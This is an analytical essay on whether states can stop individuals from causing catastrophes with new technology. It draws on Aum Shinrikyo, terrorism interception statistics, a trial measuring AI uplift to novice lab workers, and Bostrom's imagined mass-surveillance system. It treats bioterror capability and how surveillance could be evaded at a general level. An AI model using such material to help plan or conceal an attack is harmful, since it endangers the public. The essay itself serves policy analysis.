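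In an essay adapted from his book, Pinker adds that false alarms can do great harm, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. He also says that a stated probability for such a rare event is essentially a measure of somebody's confidence. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts of doom, but it also applies to his own fractions.

### The bet with Martin Rees

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, first wrote about the danger in 2002. He later offered to bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400.

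Matt Ridley quotes Rees's argument in The Spectator. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organized terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He thought rules on dangerous technology would be no better enforced than the drug laws, which amounts to the weak-control assumption.

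Pinker answered that extreme kinds of events are unlikely if they have never happened before. Bioterrorism had indeed rarely succeeded. The Rajneeshee cult's 1984 attack in Oregon made 751 people ill but killed no one, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) sets out the two men's disagreement. They agree that governments, and terrorists with specific aims, have a reason to avoid contagious weapons, because nobody can predict where an infection will spread. Rees's nightmare is a deranged loner with the right expertise who thinks there are too many people and does not care which of them die. Pinker replies that lone geniuses rarely achieve technical feats, and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Rees answers that one success is too many if the damage spreads around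 the world.

Their positions are closer than they sound. Suppose Rees was right that a million people had the capability by 2020. Suppose also that one person in a million was willing to use it, regardless of skill. The expected number of people both willing and able would be one, with a 37 per cent chance that there were none. Even if there was one, he might not have acted by the deadline. With a thousand capable people, the expected number would be 0.001. A few years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case.

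Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people and made the bet hard to settle. Rees's terms excluded natural pandemics but covered laboratory accidents. When the deadline passed, Rees and Pinker agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. According to Ridley, they decided in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public-health agencies had called a leak more likely than not. Ridley favours the leak theory and expected Pinker to win only because the agencies would not take a position. Pinker told him that he put the chance of a leak at 0.6. In 2025 most of the original members of a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to their summary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

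Neither outcome would be much evidence about the risk from malicious individuals. If the virus did come from a laboratory, its release was an accident, and stopping every plot in the world would not have prevented it. Accidents could matter even more than malice if dangerous tools spread widely. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off a catastrophe by mistake, which makes a catastrophe within the decade about 99 per cent likely. If Pinker wins, the risk of an attack could still have been substantial. Even with a 4 per cent chance of an attack each year, there would have been about an even chance of none between 2002 and 2020.

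### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo provides the best evidence of what a willing group can do, because it had most of what a lone attacker lacks. Shoko Asahara founded it in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. A decade later it had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed many more in Russia, and some estimates put its assets as high as a billion dollars. Its senior members included science graduates from leading Japanese universities. A man who had done graduate work in virology at Kyoto ran its biological programme, and a trained organic chemist led its work on nerve agents.

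Asahara taught that a final war was coming, and he came to believe that Aum had to start it. In November 1989, Aum members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. The murders came three months before the election in which Aum failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, although Kallenborn and Ackerman say the group turned to violence after that defeat. Aum went on to pursue chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes.

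It is less clear that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the attacks, concluded that they expected to survive the war under Aum's protection and rebuild the world afterwards. In Torres's test, they would probably not have pressed a button that killed everyone, but they might well have pressed one that started a world war, which could amount to devastation in Bostrom's sense.

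Aum did far less harm than it intended. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have injured anyone. In one case it used a harmless strain of bacteria. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and on 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. Aum had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned.

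The police had a good deal of evidence against Aum before the subway attack. They had suspected Aum in the lawyer's disappearance since 1989. After the Matsumoto attack they first focused on a local man whose wife was among the victims, but later in 1994 they found chemical traces of sarin in soil near one of Aum's compounds, and a newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day 1995. Aum's legal status as a religion made the police cautious, and several regional forces shared the case with no one firmly in charge. By March they were preparing large raids. Aum heard about the plans and attacked the subway two days before the raids, hoping to divert the police.

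Even this late and clumsy pressure probably saved lives. After the newspaper report, Aum destroyed most of its stock and had to make the batch for the subway in a hurry. Strictly, the plot counts as a failure of interception, but the attack might have killed many more people if the police had known nothing.

Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for their report *Aum Shinrikyo*, thought it would be a mistake to take comfort from the case. Aum wasted money, promoted people for loyalty and pursued bizarre projects, but it kept trying after repeated failures and accidents and still managed to make a nerve agent. The case supports Pinker's view on competence but counts against his view on willingness, since a whole organization, including educated people, was willing to kill on a huge scale.

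### Skill that written instructions do not convey

Aum's biologists failed partly because much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by watching others and cannot fully write down. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was public and the people building it were professional physicists, but none of them got one to work from the published papers alone. Those who succeeded had all had contact with somebody who had already built one.

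Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers the Soviet, American and some smaller programmes. She found that money, materials and documents were seldom enough. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet one of its plants took years to reproduce what another had achieved, even with the other plant's documents and some of its staff. Skills belonged to teams as much as to individuals, and programmes lost them when teams broke up or managers kept specialists from talking to one another.

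Secrecy also makes an attack harder to prepare. An illegal group cannot ask an outside expert why its experiment failed, advertise for the person it needs, or work for years in one well-equipped place without attracting attention. The threat of detection therefore reduces the number of people capable of an attack, as well as the number of capable attackers who evade interception. An interception rate measures only the second effect, so it understates what policing achieves.

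These barriers are high now. According to Feltes (2021), academics and analysts traditionally consider terrorism with nuclear devices or weaponized microorganisms unlikely, because they think terrorists would struggle to acquire such weapons. But tacit knowledge can become less important. Companies build skill into kits, machines and services, and a beginner can then buy a result that once took years of practice. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this deskilling, and point to an annual competition in which hundreds of teams of school pupils and undergraduates engineer organisms at a level that only advanced laboratories could reach not many years ago.

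They and Rees also cite the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, which a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported in 2018. This is weaker evidence about amateurs, because a specialist in that family of viruses led the team. It shows what experts, a much smaller group, can now do without a natural sample. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves conclude that terrorists' ambition has always vastly exceeded their capability, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

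### Whether AI models help beginners

An AI model might reduce the need for tacit knowledge in a way that a textbook cannot, because a beginner can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. The increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task is called uplift. Hong and colleagues measured something close to it in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of working with a virus but were safe in themselves. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

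Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. By a standard approximation, it is compatible with AI nearly trebling the completion rate or cutting it by more than three-quarters.

The individual tasks gave more information, since many more people completed one task than completed them all. In an analysis done after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect, or even lowered the chance of success.

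Small effects on single tasks can compound over a sequence. If each of three difficult steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. Using the ends of the interval instead of 1.4 gives factors of 0.4 and 18. The trial is therefore good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show whether they helped a little or a fair amount.

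The trial does not measure the effect of later models. A model that gave better advice, or that could follow an experiment as it happened, might have a much larger effect, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The participants also had a laboratory, materials and no need to hide, so their completion rate does not measure whether people could obtain a laboratory and materials or avoid detection. They were also novices, while the most worrying users might be people who already have some training.

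Developers' own reports are more current but harder for outsiders to check. In the system card (the document that describes a model's testing and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues, whose trial tested novices. A group with Aum's money and graduates is much closer to a "well-resourced" actor. Such groups are rare, so a model that helped only them would add very few able attackers, but it would help the attackers who already had the best chance.

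### Friendly and vulnerable worlds

If the Friendly World Hypothesis is true, the number of people who would like to destroy civilization hardly matters, because they will almost certainly never have an easy way to do so. Nielsen writes that he implicitly believed the hypothesis for most of his life. That belief went with the view that society should pursue basic research aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now takes the possibility of a vulnerable world seriously enough to doubt that this policy can last forever, though he does not know what should replace it.

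One argument for a friendly world is that if a catastrophe were so easy to cause, it would have happened by now. For example, if slightly rearranging some common substance could destroy the planet, natural processes would surely have produced that arrangement at some point in billions of years. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but natural processes produce arrangements at random, and so many are possible that only a tiny fraction could have occurred even in that time. A person who understands the substance can go straight to the dangerous ones. The long survival of life on Earth is therefore poor evidence against dangers that somebody has to design, though it is good evidence against those that arise by chance.

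Expert opinion can fail in the same way. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the American president at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry. He said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off, but all his experience was with conventional explosives.

Nielsen also came to think that the answer depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, which are a product of history. A world could therefore become more or less friendly without any new discovery.

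### Projecting from the attempts so far

Few people have tried to cause a catastrophe so far. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to, or perhaps more people would like to but see no way of doing it and never start. The number of attempts today would be low in either case, and would differ only if the task became easy, because more people would then try in the second case.

Suppose there is now one serious attempt per decade, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a new technology raises that chance to 1 in 2. If the number of attempts stayed the same, about 5 would succeed in a century without policing. To have a 90 per cent chance of a century with no successes, states would have to stop about 97.9 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If the technology also attracted a hundred times as many attackers, about 500 attempts would succeed without policing, and states would have to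 stop about 99.98 per cent of them to have the same chance.

Airline pilots offer some evidence of how people behave when they already have the means to kill. A pilot can kill everyone on board at almost any time, yet investigators have blamed only a handful of airliner crashes since 1980 on deliberate acts by pilots. In 2015, for example, a Germanwings co-pilot flew into a mountainside in the French Alps and killed 150 people. The rarity of such crashes suggests that very few people will commit mass murder just because they can. But airlines choose and monitor their pilots, and nobody would choose the users of a technology that anyone could make at home. The number of passengers also limits the harm a pilot can do, so the record doesn't show how many people would act only if they could cause a much bigger disaster.

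Even if technology does not change, a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If successful attacks came at a steady average of one per decade, there would be a 5 per cent chance of thirty years without one. The record is even less informative about a technology that does not exist yet, because Aum's scientists and most other plotters failed at steps that the technology might remove. A government that sees one serious plot in ten years cannot tell from that figure whether an easier method would lead to one plot or a hundred in the next ten.

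## How well states stop individuals today

No state has yet had to stop people armed with a technology that could devastate civilization, so the evidence comes from how states deal with ordinary killers and terrorists. Controlling such people takes four separate capacities, and a state can be good at one but poor at another.

| Capacity | What the state does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Makes people afraid to try | People who care about punishment and expect to face it |
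| Detection | Learns that somebody is preparing an attack | Visible preparations, and somebody who notices and reports them |
| Interception | Stops the attack in time | An early enough warning, legal power to act, and officers within reach |
| Incapacitation | Keeps a dangerous person from acting, usually in prison | A way to pick out that person beforehand |

Preventive policing consists of detection and interception. Deterrence and incapacitation reduce the number of attempts that the police have to detect and intercept.

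### Fear of punishment

Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that punishment deters best when it is certain, severe and swift. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for an American defence project, found that certainty has the most influence on behaviour and severity the least. Certainty here means the perceived risk of being caught. Drunken driving, for example, became less common after a publicized crackdown but returned to its old level once drivers realized they were still unlikely to be caught. Tyler also cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect.

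Even the certainty of punishment usually has a weak effect. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Mears and Stafford (2025) say in *Getting Deterrence Right* that it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. Most studies look only at certainty, although it interacts with the severity and speed of punishment. For instance, longer sentences might achieve very little where offenders are rarely caught.

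The threat of arrest does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack, so Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against the apocalyptic residual "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". Deterrence might still work on some other attackers in his "easy nukes" story, such as extortionists, who have to stay alive and free to enjoy the money. Tyler similarly concludes from research on terrorism, which he says is not well developed, that people do not usually become terrorists by weighing costs and benefits, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end terrorism.

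Tyler sees more promise in legitimacy, people's belief that the authorities are entitled to make rules and decisions. Legitimacy makes people more likely to obey the law and more willing to report crimes and identify criminals. Such reporting matters for stopping plots because the police often learn of them from the public.

### Solving murders and preventing them

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there were 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The homicide rate and the share of cases that authorities solve vary widely between countries. The figures below are approximate and come from official statistics of the early to mid-2020s, except for Brazil's share of solved cases, which a research institute estimated.

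| Country | Homicides per 100,000 people per year | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.2 to 0.3 | About 95% |
| Germany | Just under 1 | Over 90% |
| United States | 5 | About 61% |
| Brazil | About 20 | A little over a third |

The shares of murders solved are only roughly comparable between countries. The Japanese and German figures include attempted murders, which are easier to solve because the victim can often name the attacker. The Brazilian estimate counts a murder as solved only if prosecutors brought charges. American police can count a murder as solved if they identify the killer and he is already dead, so when a man kills fifty people and then himself, all fifty murders can count as solved.

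These figures do not measure prevention. Suppose ten people in each of two towns set out to commit murder. In the first town, all ten succeed and the police catch them all. In the second, the police stop nine, and the tenth kills somebody and escapes. The second town has nine fewer deaths, even though it solved none of its murders and the first solved all of them. Solving murders helps prevent later ones by removing repeat killers and making capture more certain, but it cannot help if the first attack is the catastrophe.

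Even a state with great resources can take years to identify one careful person. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He worked alone and made many of the parts himself from scrap, so they were hard to trace. The FBI-led task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff without identifying him. In 1995, newspapers published his long essay against industrial society, as he had demanded, and his brother recognized the ideas and the phrasing. That led to his arrest in April 1996, nearly 18 years after the first bomb.

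The FBI spent almost seven years investigating the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. For much of that time it focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist whose lawsuit the government later settled for $5.8 million. By 2008 investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory who had helped the FBI examine the anthrax. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, but a National Research Council committee said in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If Ivins was guilty, the attacker had authorized access to the material and worked among the people best qualified to catch him.

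In both cases the attacker had time to do much more harm. Kaczynski paused his campaign for six years, and the anthrax letters stopped after a few weeks, though no one had been arrested. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, but the harm from a contagious agent would have kept growing while the FBI investigated.

### Terrorist plots

Data on terrorism come closer to measuring prevention, because they include attacks that did not happen. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of extremist crimes by people who radicalized in the United States, covering 1990 to 2021. In 42.8 per cent of 1,201 planned property crimes and violent plots, the perpetrators got as far as using a weapon. The police foiled about half of the 1,201, and just over 8 per cent failed because of a mistake, a faulty weapon or a change of target.

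Plots to kill or injure at least four people were less successful. The police foiled 63.8 per cent of these mass-casualty plots before any attack, and another 8.3 per cent failed. The plotters used a weapon in the remaining 27.9 per cent, but only 9.1 per cent of all mass-casualty plots harmed at least four people.

If the foiled plots would otherwise have failed as often as the ones the police missed, the American interception rate for mass-casualty plots was about 64 per cent. In the earlier example with 8 attempts a year, where a single success would be catastrophic, states needed to stop about 99.987 per cent. A police force with the American record would miss about 2,700 times as many attempts as that rate allows. Where devastation would take 300 destroyed cities, the required rate was only about 65 per cent, close to the American rate. Whether the American record is adequate therefore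 depends on how much damage one success can do.

European figures are lower, but they cover all kinds of terrorist attack, so they are not comparable with the American rate for mass-casualty plots. Member states of the European Union reported 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 were completed, 19 foiled and 5 failed, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025). For 2025 they reported 45, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026). The foiled share rose from 33 to 44 per cent, mainly because there were fewer completed attacks. Fewer people may have tried.

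### Lone attackers and groups

The evidence that lone attackers are the hardest to stop is weak, although people often assume it because such attackers have no accomplices to betray them. *An Analysis of Terrorist Attack Perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon et al., 2024) covers more than 140 people convicted of extremist offences. Of the 44 who acted alone, 30 per cent completed their plan, compared with 41 per cent of the 79 who belonged to a group. Lone attackers were also more likely to signal their intentions online.

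With so few people, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The sample also leaves out attackers who died, such as the four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005, because courts cannot convict them. Suicide attackers are more likely than others to have completed their plans.

The American data are inconclusive. Jensen and colleagues estimated that acting alone roughly doubled the odds of getting as far as using a weapon, after allowing for other features of the plot, but the result was not statistically significant. By a standard approximation, the estimate is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds nearly six times as high.

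Lone attackers carry out only a few hundred of the 7,000 to 10,000 terrorist attacks worldwide each year, according to HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. A lone attacker who wanted to use a very destructive technology would also have to succeed where Aum Shinrikyo failed with a large staff, unless the technology had become much easier to use.

### How the police find out

Members of the public gave the first warning of about a third of the mass-casualty plots that American police foiled, and relatives or friends of the plotter gave the first warning of nearly another tenth. Informants and undercover officers accounted for about a quarter, and police surveillance for only about 2 per cent. Neither the number of police in the plotter's area nor the distance to the nearest FBI office made a clear difference to whether a plot succeeded. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) also found that conventional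 law enforcement stopped most of the 176 thwarted or failed plots he examined against American targets. He rejects the usual view that intelligence agencies fail because they cannot "connect the dots".

Plots that required hard-to-get weapons or hard-to-attack targets had 82 per cent lower odds of success. Explosives and toxic agents take time to collect, and other people may notice. An American who buys a gun legally usually attracts no suspicion, and firearms became the most common weapon in the most recent decade of the data. A Type-1 technology would resemble a gun in this respect, because its ingredients would be ordinary and its user would need little preparation.

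The length of a plot matters for the same reason. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, starts from the point that the longer plots last, the more of them are under way at any moment. If 20 plots begin each year and each lasts nine months, 15 are usually in progress. If each lasts a week, there are none on most days, and the police have nothing to find. Suppose, for simplicity, that the police have the same chance of discovering a plot on every day that it lasts:

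*interception rate = 1 − exp(−discovery rate × length of plot)*

A force that stops 64 per cent of nine-month plots would stop about 74 per cent of year-long plots, but only 2.6 per cent of week-long plots and 0.4 per cent of day-long ones. To stop 99.987 per cent of nine-month plots, it would have to discover them nearly nine times as fast. These figures assume that a plot is equally likely to be discovered on any day, which is a simplification, since plotters probably attract more attention when they buy materials or choose a target than when they are only thinking. But the figures suggest that we can learn little from today's record about Bostrom's "very easy nukes", which one person could build in an afternoon.

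An early warning helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. His schools had referred him three times to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme, which closed his case each time, largely because he had no clear ideology. Such decisions look much easier in hindsight, because most people who say alarming things never act on them. Jensen and colleagues report that the FBI has had more than 3,000 terrorism investigations open at once, while their dataset contains about 45 extremist crimes a year.

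### Plots that the counts miss or exaggerate

An interception rate is the share of serious attempts that are stopped, and nobody knows how many serious attempts there are. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, show that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results when researchers count plots instead of completed attacks. They prefer to include plots where data exist, but those data also have problems.

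Some plotters give up without anyone noticing. In the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser notes that plots sometimes collapse because the plotter makes an amateurish mistake or has a change of heart. He counts a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of a jihadist intention, a specific target (or a clear official statement that an attack was coming) and material steps such as getting weapons. Looser criteria would increase the count of foiled plots and make the police look more effective. Deterring plotters through fear of arrest should also count as a police success, but those plotters will usually be missing from the data.

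Informants can create the opposite problem by producing plots that would not otherwise have existed. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had planted what they thought were bombs outside synagogues. An informant had proposed the attack, supplied the fake bombs and offered the leader $250,000. In 2023 a federal judge ordered three of the men released and sharply criticized the FBI for inventing the conspiracy. It is hard to say what the men would have done without the informant.

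In Jensen and colleagues' data, informants or undercover officers helped foil 316 of the plots, roughly half of all those the police stopped. If none of the 316 would have existed without them, the foiled share of all property crimes and violent plots falls from about 50 per cent to about 32 per cent. The lower figure is surely too pessimistic, because many of the suspects were already looking for weapons or recruits, but nobody knows how many.

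The authorities can also fail to recognize an attack. After the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984, health investigators first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate a year later, when the cult's leader publicly accused some of his own followers. If nobody in the cult had spoken, the outbreak would probably still be on record as an accident. An attack that killed thousands would prompt a far more thorough investigation, so this problem mainly affects small and failed attacks, which might otherwise have alerted the police that somebody was trying.

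### Locking up dangerous people

Tyler cites an estimate that imprisonment reduces the general crime rate by only about 6 per cent, because someone else usually takes over the criminal opportunity, as when a new drug dealer replaces one who has gone to prison. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, also points to evidence that prison can make people more likely to reoffend. Replacement might not be a problem with the apocalyptic residual, since imprisoning someone who wants to end the world doesn't create an opportunity for someone else. Imprisoning such people could therefore be unusually effective if the police knew who they were.

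El Salvador declared a state of emergency against its gangs in March 2022 and has since jailed more than 1 per cent of its population. The official homicide rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024. It had already fallen from more than 100 in 2015, and the government excludes killings by the police, but few observers doubt that the drop is real. Gang members were fairly easy to identify, however, because many had tattoos, criminal records or neighbours who knew them. By contrast, 68 per cent of the people in the American extremism data had no known criminal history.

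To imprison such people before they act, a state would have to rely on weak evidence. Bostrom imagines a government that locks up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a state could achieve even this ratio only with a method that wrongly picks out no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

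### Strong states and weak ones

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, for example by collecting taxes, registering its inhabitants and enforcing its laws. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is rulers' ability to act without consulting anyone, and infrastructural power is their ability to carry out their decisions throughout society. A dictator can have a great deal of despotic power but very little infrastructural power. Preventive policing depends mainly on infrastructural power.

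Fragile states have little ability to stop individuals. In Haiti, armed gangs controlled most of the capital in 2025, and the police could not enter many districts, let alone search them for secret laboratories. In the earlier example, one unpoliced country of about a million people used up the whole world's allowance for failure, and Haiti has more than 11 million. Haiti has few laboratories and few trained biologists, so its share of the world's capable attackers is probably much smaller than its share of the population, but an attacker from elsewhere could move there.

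China is close to the other extreme. It registers households, requires people to give their real names to buy a phone number, and employs local workers to watch small groups of homes. It reports about 0.5 homicides per 100,000 people, and its police claim to solve more than 99 per cent of them. Yet in November 2024 a man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai and killed 35. Five days later a former student killed eight people with a knife at a college in Wuxi. Two such attacks are very few for a country of 1.4 billion people, but they show that even China does not make mass murder "virtually impossible".

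It is difficult to tell whether close policing explains China's low rate, because Japan reports a lower one with much less intrusive methods. Both countries also keep guns away from almost everyone, which reduces the harm from attacks that the police fail to stop. On 14 December 2012 a man with a knife wounded 23 children at a primary school in Henan province, and all of them survived. On the same day a man with a rifle killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Neither country intercepted its attacker, so the difference in deaths was probably due mostly to the weapons. Even strict gun laws can fail against someone with enough skill and patience. In 2022 a man in Japan shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made at home.

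Closely policed states also have more ways to hide their failures. The Chinese authorities took about a day to announce how many people had died in Zhuhai, while censors removed videos and comments. Pressure on the police to report murders as solved can lead to the wrong person being convicted. In 2010 a Chinese court cleared Zhao Zuohai, who had spent 11 years in custody for murder, after his supposed victim came home alive. The Soviet Union had informers and internal passports, but Andrei Chikatilo murdered more than 50 people there between 1978 and 1990, and the state executed another man for the first of these killings.

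An interception rate for a closely policed state would probably be too high, because its government can conceal attacks that succeed and describe peaceful opponents as terrorists it has stopped. Democracies also have reasons to exaggerate the plots they foil, but journalists, defence lawyers and courts can examine their claims. The available figures are therefore not enough to tell whether closely policed states prevent individual attacks better.

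### Whether control is growing or eroding

Bostrom thinks the trend towards closer monitoring of citizens is much faster and more robust than any trend towards effective global governance. Encryption might not hold back this monitoring, because a state able to watch people in their homes could see what they typed and read without breaking the encryption.

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that new technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack, and that this undermines states' ability to enforce the law. This is a problem for proposals to increase surveillance, because they rely on the same states that are losing power. The only plausible solution Torres sees is a world government run by a friendly superintelligence.

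In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Torres illustrates the danger with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Three people load ten million tiny drones, each with an explosive charge, into three lorries and send them into New York. If a tenth of the drones reach a target, they kill a million people. Torres uses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for this kind of threat, and fears that a state which cannot protect people from it will lose what Hobbes saw as its main justification.

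The police would have more chances to catch the attackers in this scenario than Torres suggests. Three people who bought ten million drones and armed them would need suppliers, explosives, money and somewhere to work, and any of these could expose them. Torres has a stronger case on crimes that cross borders. The FBI caught a Californian who used malicious software to spy on women and girls and blackmail them, but Wittes and Blum point out that he might have escaped punishment if he had lived in a country that was unwilling or unable to pursue him. A state that watches its own residents closely may still have no power over an attacker abroad.

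Torres also admits that defensive technologies may stay ahead, or that new tools may not empower individuals as much as expected. Events since 2019 have not settled the question. NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists* summarizes an annual speech by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He said that MI5 had caught potential attackers who were using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. His greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might use it to develop biological weapons.

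Bostrom and Torres could both be right, because they describe different quantities. Better monitoring raises the share of attempts that states stop, while more accessible weapons raise the number of people able to attack. If each decade a state halved the share of attempts it missed but the number of attempts tripled, successful attacks would still increase by half. Bostrom's comparison with global governance does not settle whether successful attacks will increase, because that depends on whether monitoring improves faster than the number of attempts grows.

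The American data show some improvement in stopping plots with conventional weapons. The share of plots that the police foiled rose from about 41 per cent in the 1990s to about 56 per cent in 2011–2021, and the share that achieved their immediate goals fell from 48.4 to 25.4 per cent. Part of this is because property crimes, which usually succeed, became less common and mass-casualty plots, which usually fail, became more common. In Jensen and colleagues' statistical model, which controls for the type of plot, plots after 2002 were still less likely to achieve their goals, but there was no clear change in the chance that the plotters would use a weapon at all.

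This evidence strongly supports the weak-control assumption as a description of how states police individuals now. No state, from Haiti to China, makes grave crimes virtually impossible, and more than a third of known mass-casualty plots in the United States are not foiled. The word "default" has much less support as a forecast, since El Salvador's homicide rate and America's record against plots both changed greatly within a few decades. Today's record is also not a fixed baseline for judging new measures. If the United States had introduced a surveillance programme in 2001 and later compared its results with the 1990s, it might have credited the programme with improvements that came from more tips, more informants or a change in the kinds of plot people attempted.

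## Surveillance of whole populations

American police stopped most of the mass-casualty plots they knew of, but the first warning came from surveillance in only about 2 per cent of the plots they foiled. Bostrom thinks a Type-1 vulnerability could instead require the state to watch everyone. Keeping a dangerous idea secret fails if somebody can rediscover it, and restricting materials fails if they are already widely available. A state that watched everyone closely enough could intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, whatever materials they used.

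### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a state could use such a system.

The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The tag has to show what its wearer is doing at all times, which requires power and a connection. A plotter could cover the cameras or put the tag on somebody else. The authorities could investigate every interruption, but many would be accidental. If each tag failed for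 one hour a year, about 900,000 people would be unmonitored at any moment, more than a hundred times the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Software then classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. It has to recognize preparations for an attack that may have no precedent, so there might be no recordings to train it on. Someone would have to tell its operators what to look for, and a description good enough to recognize a weapon might be good enough to build it. Szilard faces the same problem in the "easy nukes" story. A plotter who found out what set off the alarm could also divide the work into innocent-looking tasks.

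When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches, listens and decides what to do. The officers must spot a few real plots among many false alarms, and people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

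Bostrom mentions an alternative in a note, in which the system could send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating. Suppose each viewer had a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent scene and a 20 per cent chance of suspecting a real plot. About 3 per cent of innocent scenes would be reported, compared with 99.8 per cent of plots. But this works only if the viewers make their mistakes independently. If work on a dangerous pathogen looks like ordinary laboratory work, nearly all the viewers will miss it.

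The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a rapid-response unit. Help has to arrive before the attacker finishes, wherever he is, and questioning him through the tag gives him a reason to hurry. In Bostrom's account, the police may arrest the few people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. That might work with a burglar, but if someone is willing to die and has a nearly finished bomb, the police would not have time for repeated warnings and would have to use force earlier and on weaker evidence.

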